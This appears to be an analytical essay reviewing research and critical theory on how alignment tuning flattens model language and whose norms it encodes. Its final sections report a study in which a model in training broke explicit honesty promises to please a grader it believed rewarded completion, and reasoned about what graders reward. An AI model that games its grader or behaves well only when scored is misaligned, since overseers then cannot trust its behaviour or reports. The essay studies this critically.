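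A reward model's single score can reflect many criteria, as an exam mark does. The score depends on the whole prompt and the whole response, so a reward model could score "stately, plump" highly in a novel and badly in a medical note. A single score also doesn't force responses to be alike. In the idealised formula for the tuned model, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had before tuning.

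Tuning reduces variety when the rewards differ slightly. Suppose labellers prefer one metaphor to another 62% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of half a point in reward. If the two metaphors start out equally likely and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred one by about 148, and the other appears less than 1% of the time. The strongest version of the one-dimensionality claim seems to be that tuning can turn a mild majority preference into near-uniformity, though the authors don't make this argument.

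There is some evidence that reward models create such differences. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely among responses of similar quality, and also among responses that raters disagreed about. Some of the drop among responses of similar quality would occur with any imperfect judge, because smaller differences are harder to detect.

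Hua and Raley (2026) make a related argument from literary theory in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*. They contend that an optimisation procedure can measure how improbable a phrase is but can't distinguish an error from an invention. A fabricated citation and the four-horned unicorns in a famous GPT-2 story are both improbable, and only a reader can say which is worth keeping. (Hua works at Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers.) They offer an argument rather than evidence, and it goes too far, because a reward model learns from people's rankings and people can reward an invention that works. Whether they usually do is an empirical question.

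### Base and aligned models side by side

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with aligned versions of it. In the poetry test, the 70-billion-parameter base model and two aligned models each wrote five short poems on each of four topics, and human judges made 720 pairwise comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Pleasantness correlated modestly with overall preference (0.34), while originality had almost no correlation with it (−0.08). If labellers judge the way these people did, a reward model will learn to favour pleasant writing. Four topics is a very small sample, but this test comes much closer than the *Ulysses* experiment to showing what alignment does to literary language.

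West and Potts also asked the models for random integers from 0 to 10. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, while the base model favoured it much more weakly. Tuning exaggerated a bias that the base model already had, which complicates the idea that a social norm corrects a statistical one.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) further supports the distinction between the two norms. The researchers tested how well the base and aligned models in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. For each decision, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They ran the same comparison on games played only once and on choices between lotteries. The table counts how often each kind of model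 predicted people better, excluding pairs that gave unusable predictions.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won about five to one when both kinds of model received the same plain prompt, so the difference comes from the weights. Aligned models did better in the opening round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but lost their lead once the players had a history with each other. Shapira and colleagues infer that alignment teaches a model how people ought to behave, which helps until people start to bluff and retaliate.

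That fits Hristova and colleagues' theory, but "ought" here could mean what people approve of or what game theory prescribes. Shapira and colleagues describe aligned behaviour as cooperative and fair, but they also show that aligned models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few labellers would approve of. The results show a shift towards textbook answers more clearly than a shift towards social approval. The study also covers only choices between two or three options, so it provides little evidence about prose.

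In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety was lost at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release every intermediate version. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. Two finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. In the version trained to reason at length, nearly all of the loss came in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate answers from two other models, before any training on rewards or preference rankings. Models that skipped imitation and were trained directly on rewards kept 93% on average.

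This weakens the claim that a single number flattens language. The rewards in those models were mostly for checkable tasks such as maths, code and following instructions, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a reward for taste. Still, narrow examples can cause most of the flattening on their own. Hristova and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to include those examples, so the evidence weakens their explanation more than their general claim.

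In creative writing, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means identical. Variety of wording rose, from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning model. Karouzos and colleagues describe models that use varied vocabulary to say much the same thing. Nearly the opposite happened to the Buck Mulligan story, which kept its outline while its words became vaguer. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge was also an aligned model and may favor the same kind of writing, but readers would probably also find many of the base model's stories worse.

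### The river of time

The best-known evidence of sameness in model responses comes from Jiang and colleagues, who sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. Different models also resembled each other. When 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, most responses called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Jiang and colleagues did not compare base and aligned models, and they leave open whether pre-training, alignment or something else is the cause.

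Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Responses that answer the same request with different ideas already score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In a new set of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

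The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model could repeat it simply because it has learned the statistical norm. Nobody has measured how often people would use the metaphor, and without comparisons to people and to a base model, the model's use of it can't count as evidence about alignment.

### Do users align themselves too?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the responses they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% under the most effective rewordings. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, but the fall in the most common idea's share gives users who want less predictable responses a reason to learn how to word their requests.

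Hristova and colleagues regard this kind of learning as part of alignment. Developers adjust the model to people, who also adjust their own language to what they believe works with the model. Their main example is Quicksilver OS, a prompt that addresses the chatbot as an operating system, with a menu of apps and slash commands. They also mention programming languages designed for writing prompts. Anecdotes and a medical study they cite suggest that code-like prompts work little better than ordinary sentences, in which case these users didn't need to imitate a machine.

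The examples show that some enthusiasts wrote this way in 2023. The authors acknowledge that people had already learned to type clipped keywords into search engines. That habit didn't obviously change how people wrote to their friends. Yet the authors conclude that steering how people use language is the most profound effect of language models. To support that, someone would have to follow the same people's writing outside the chat window, before and after they took up chatbots, and compare it with the writing of people who didn't.

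## How does this critique differ from technical accounts of alignment?

Technical researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it does what its designers or users intend. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, quotes a typical definition, which describes the challenge as getting systems to do what their builders want, especially once the systems are "more intelligent and capable than their human designers". That condition matters because RLHF relies on people to tell good responses from bad ones. If a system writes a program that none of its overseers can follow, they can only reward what looks right to them.

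Hristova and colleagues start from a similar problem, which is how to bring the language that "increasingly capable machines" produce into line with what people need and want. They mostly discuss what models say, whereas technical researchers also worry about what a system does, such as the code it runs or the test it cheats on. They object that engineers describe the problem too simply, as a "techno-moralistic" exercise in training and testing a model against a standard somebody has already chosen. Hristova and colleagues stress that their argument is "not that language models are flawed, or that alignment efforts are misguided".

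They also ask where such a standard could come from. If a model can produce any statement of human values from numeric weights, they wonder what is left outside the model to align it with, and whether that would have to become numbers too. RLHF does turn the standard into numbers, through the reward model. But people's reasons for valuing honesty don't become weights just because a model can write about honesty, so we can still appeal to those reasons as something outside the model.

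| | Technical research | Magee and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can developers make a system do what they or its users intend? | Whose intentions does it follow, and what does this do to language and its users? |
| What counts as failure | The system pursues something else, perhaps unnoticed | A few people's norms pass for everyone's, or meaning gets lost |
| Evidence | Controlled experiments, benchmarks, measurements inside the model | Conversations with chatbots, close reading, the history of linguistics and psychoanalysis |
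| Remedy | Better training, testing and oversight | A better description of the problem, and a redesigned social setting |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Magee and his co-authors write mostly about defining the purpose, because that requires deciding whose purposes count. They offer much less on building and verifying, where a system can go wrong even if everyone agrees on its purpose.

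### What they would have developers do

Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) make the fullest recommendations, in *Truth machines*. They argue that InstructGPT blends several ideas of truth into one confident answer without telling the user. Pre-training favours whatever many people have written, labellers compare answers with what they know of the world, and the instruction to be helpful favours whatever is useful.

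They tested this by asking GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size to complete "Two plus two equals" with one word, 100 times each. The larger models without instruction tuning were more likely to answer "five", doing so in up to a quarter of cases. The authors trace this to George Orwell's *1984*, in which a totalitarian party can decree that two and two make five. Similar sums that Orwell didn't use produced much less variation. Instruction tuning removed the answer from all but one model. They conclude that developers should treat truth as a kind of design brief, choosing one model to explore literary associations and another to give an agreed expert answer.

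Munn and colleagues suggest three improvements:

- More sociality, for example through systems in which one component produces answers and another criticises them, or in which people and machines check facts together.
- A "thicker" reality to test claims against. A model might learn by acting in a virtual world, or developers might look inside it for a signal that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.
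- A carefully designed setting, or "stage", in which models know their limits and defer to other authorities, and in which the tolerance for falsehood depends on the use. Advertising copy can take liberties that medical advice can't.

Much of this is engineering, so Munn and colleagues clearly don't want to replace technical work with social criticism. Searching for an internal truth signal would be most useful where nobody can check an answer, which is the case that worries technical researchers. The staging proposal is more distinctive. Few organisations can afford to alter a model, but most can decide where to use it and who checks its output. Munn and colleagues call large corporations the current "stage managers", but don't say who should have the power to overrule those corporations.

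Their appendix accidentally shows how hard it is to know one's limits. They asked InstructGPT what we could conclude about a vaccine if 70% of the people who caught a disease had been vaccinated. InstructGPT suggested that the vaccine was effective. They call this a logical inconsistency and say that one could infer the opposite, at least about preventing the disease. Neither conclusion follows without knowing how much of the population was vaccinated. If 90% was, vaccinated people are catching the disease at about a quarter of the rate of everyone else, so the vaccine works well. If only half was, they are catching it at more than twice the rate. A labeller who reasoned as they did would have rewarded a wrong answer because of a statistical mistake, not because of anyone's values.

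### Aligned for whom?

LaCroix borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not carry it out as the principal would like. Misalignment can arise along three axes: the objective may be a poor proxy for what people want, people may lack information about what the system is doing, or the principals may want different things. Success on one axis doesn't guarantee success on the others. In predictive policing, for instance, records of past arrests are a biased proxy, and the communities most affected are least able to correct the system. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this, and concludes that this is ultimately a matter of governance.

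The chain of web writers, labellers and customers that Magee and his co-authors describe fits on the principals axis of LaCroix's framework. The framework has the advantage of also accounting for technical failures, and LaCroix says explicitly that it complements methods such as RLHF rather than replacing them.

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the main problem is that alignment lets a few companies decide which kinds of knowledge a model reproduces. They want to give communities more control by fitting alignment to a particular context, leaving room for disagreement, and letting the people affected take part. Their two test cases are a chatbot that advises voters and a video game character, and one set of norms probably wouldn't suit both.

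Peter and Devlin recognise the limits of participation. Annotators tend to put what they think their employer expects ahead of their own views, so hiring more varied annotators may not produce more varied norms. Peter and Devlin also describe an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped draw up principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that these principles overlapped little with its own, yet adopted only one of them in its later models.

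In January 2026 Anthropic published the document that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, and that the company uses it directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) says that in late 2025 an outsider named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used this description in training, so for a while people were using a model whose governing document they couldn't read.

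Publishing the constitution answers much of the complaint about hidden norms. Anyone can now read the text, quote it against Anthropic, and reuse it freely. Some of the norms are still hidden, because the constitution doesn't include the data and rankings that Anthropic makes from it, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the position of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour the model displays. A constitution is good evidence of the intended behaviour but much weaker evidence of what the model does.

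It does little about who writes the norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Readers at least know whom to argue with, which most users of InstructGPT did not. But the reviewers can only advise, and Anthropic decides what to adopt. There is also a small circularity, because Anthropic had already trained the Claude models towards its values before they helped write the next version.

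### Left-wing, capitalist, or both?

One reply to the critique is that the model does contain a few people's norms, and that they are good norms. Hagendorff (2025) argues roughly this in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are progressive concerns. Honesty means siding with the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and the people who reject that consensus are more often on the far right. On this view, researchers who treat a left-wing lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

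Hagendorff admits that many studies of models' left-wing lean have poor methods, especially those that use multiple-choice questionnaires, but is convinced because so many of them agree. Their agreement is good evidence only if they don't share the same flaws. The claim that the lean is inevitable is weaker still. Hagendorff points out that current alignment leaves out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value. But if developers could have included these values and didn't, the lean comes partly from their choice. Hagendorff's other evidence is largely correlations, such as better health under liberal state governments in the US. None of it shows that an honest and harmless answer about tax has to be left-wing.

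*Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) interprets the same norms from further left, using the Marxist idea that the dominant ideology is the outlook of the ruling class, which the rest of society takes for neutral truth. Kronlund-Drouault argues that AI companies, as capitalist corporations, will align their models with their class interests. On this view, we should expect the models to seem neutral even though they serve those interests.

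The evidence is thin. Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Trotskyist texts and measured the distance between words in its internal representation. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. Kronlund-Drouault describes these pairs as cherry-picked. They suggest that partisan text can change a model's associations, but they are little evidence of what companies do to commercial models. Kronlund-Drouault also concedes that the theory does not easily explain political conflicts over gender.

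As descriptions, Hagendorff's and Kronlund-Drouault's claims can both be right. Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that "bias" is always relative to something, even when the comparison is unstated, and cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. A model that objects to racist jokes and takes private ownership for granted is left-wing compared with the average American voter and capitalist compared with a Trotskyist.

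Hagendorff and Kronlund-Drouault give competing explanations of the norms. Hagendorff derives them from taking harm and truth seriously, while Kronlund-Drouault derives them from profit. The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, since a polite and accurate assistant is also good for business. The customer-assistant rule in OpenAI's labelling instructions, for example, served both purposes. A useful test would look for cases where the predictions differ, such as whether a model gives full and accurate help to workers organising against one of its developer's big customers. Neither Hagendorff nor Kronlund-Drouault ran such a test.

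### A failure that nobody's norms endorse

These disputes are all about which norms a model should follow, but a model can also fail in ways that no labeller, customer or company wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one such failure. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves identically to an intent-aligned model, which does what its developers or users intend.

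To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented memos, news articles and papers, because it might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised it as a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

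They did this at two stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late one, where the rate rose from 9% to 87%. The late-stage copies with the 9% rate believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. When they kept their promises, they went against what they believed their developer wanted because they thought honesty would score well.

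A second experiment used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little, so the training seems to have made it more responsive to the grader in particular, not just more obedient.

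The results come from coding tasks and from a model without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 behaves this way. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same thing in another model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

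Asking whose values OpenAI encoded doesn't explain this by itself. Suppose a perfectly representative panel wrote the grader's criteria, as Peter and Devlin might like. A reward-seeking model would meet the panel's criteria throughout training, and might stop as soon as it believed that nobody was scoring it. The model could do this without adopting the panel's values, even if those values were excellent. We would still need to explain why it learned to track the grader instead of what the grader was supposed to measure. Højmark and colleagues suggest that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so further training tends to favour it. That explanation would apply whatever the grader's values were.

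LaCroix's framework does somewhat better, because overseers who can't tell the two kinds of model apart lack information. But LaCroix also equates an AI's values with the objective function people program. Two models could share an objective function and earn the same scores even though one follows the developer and the other follows the grader.

The critique explains part of the result. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents. It's reasonable to ask who decided what to reward in training, and what commercial pressure they were under. The answers might explain why the model put finishing tasks ahead of honesty, but not why it became honest when its beliefs about the grader changed.

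The study also casts doubt on whether conversations with a chatbot reveal its norms. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked, a model concludes that it should side with users because that is what graders will reward. Anyone who saw the model's choice without this reasoning would think it put users first.

The late model clearly resembles the bot that Magee and his co-authors described, which had to please both the user and the Big Other, but this is an inference that the experiment doesn't test. Højmark and colleagues measured how behaviour changes with beliefs about a grader, which can happen without a subject or a desire for approval. If anything, the late model is a poor example of a superego. People with a superego feel guilty even when nobody is watching, while this model was more like a child who behaves only when there is a reward for it. But OpenAI hadn't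 yet given it any safety training, which Magee and his co-authors would expect to be the source of a superego.
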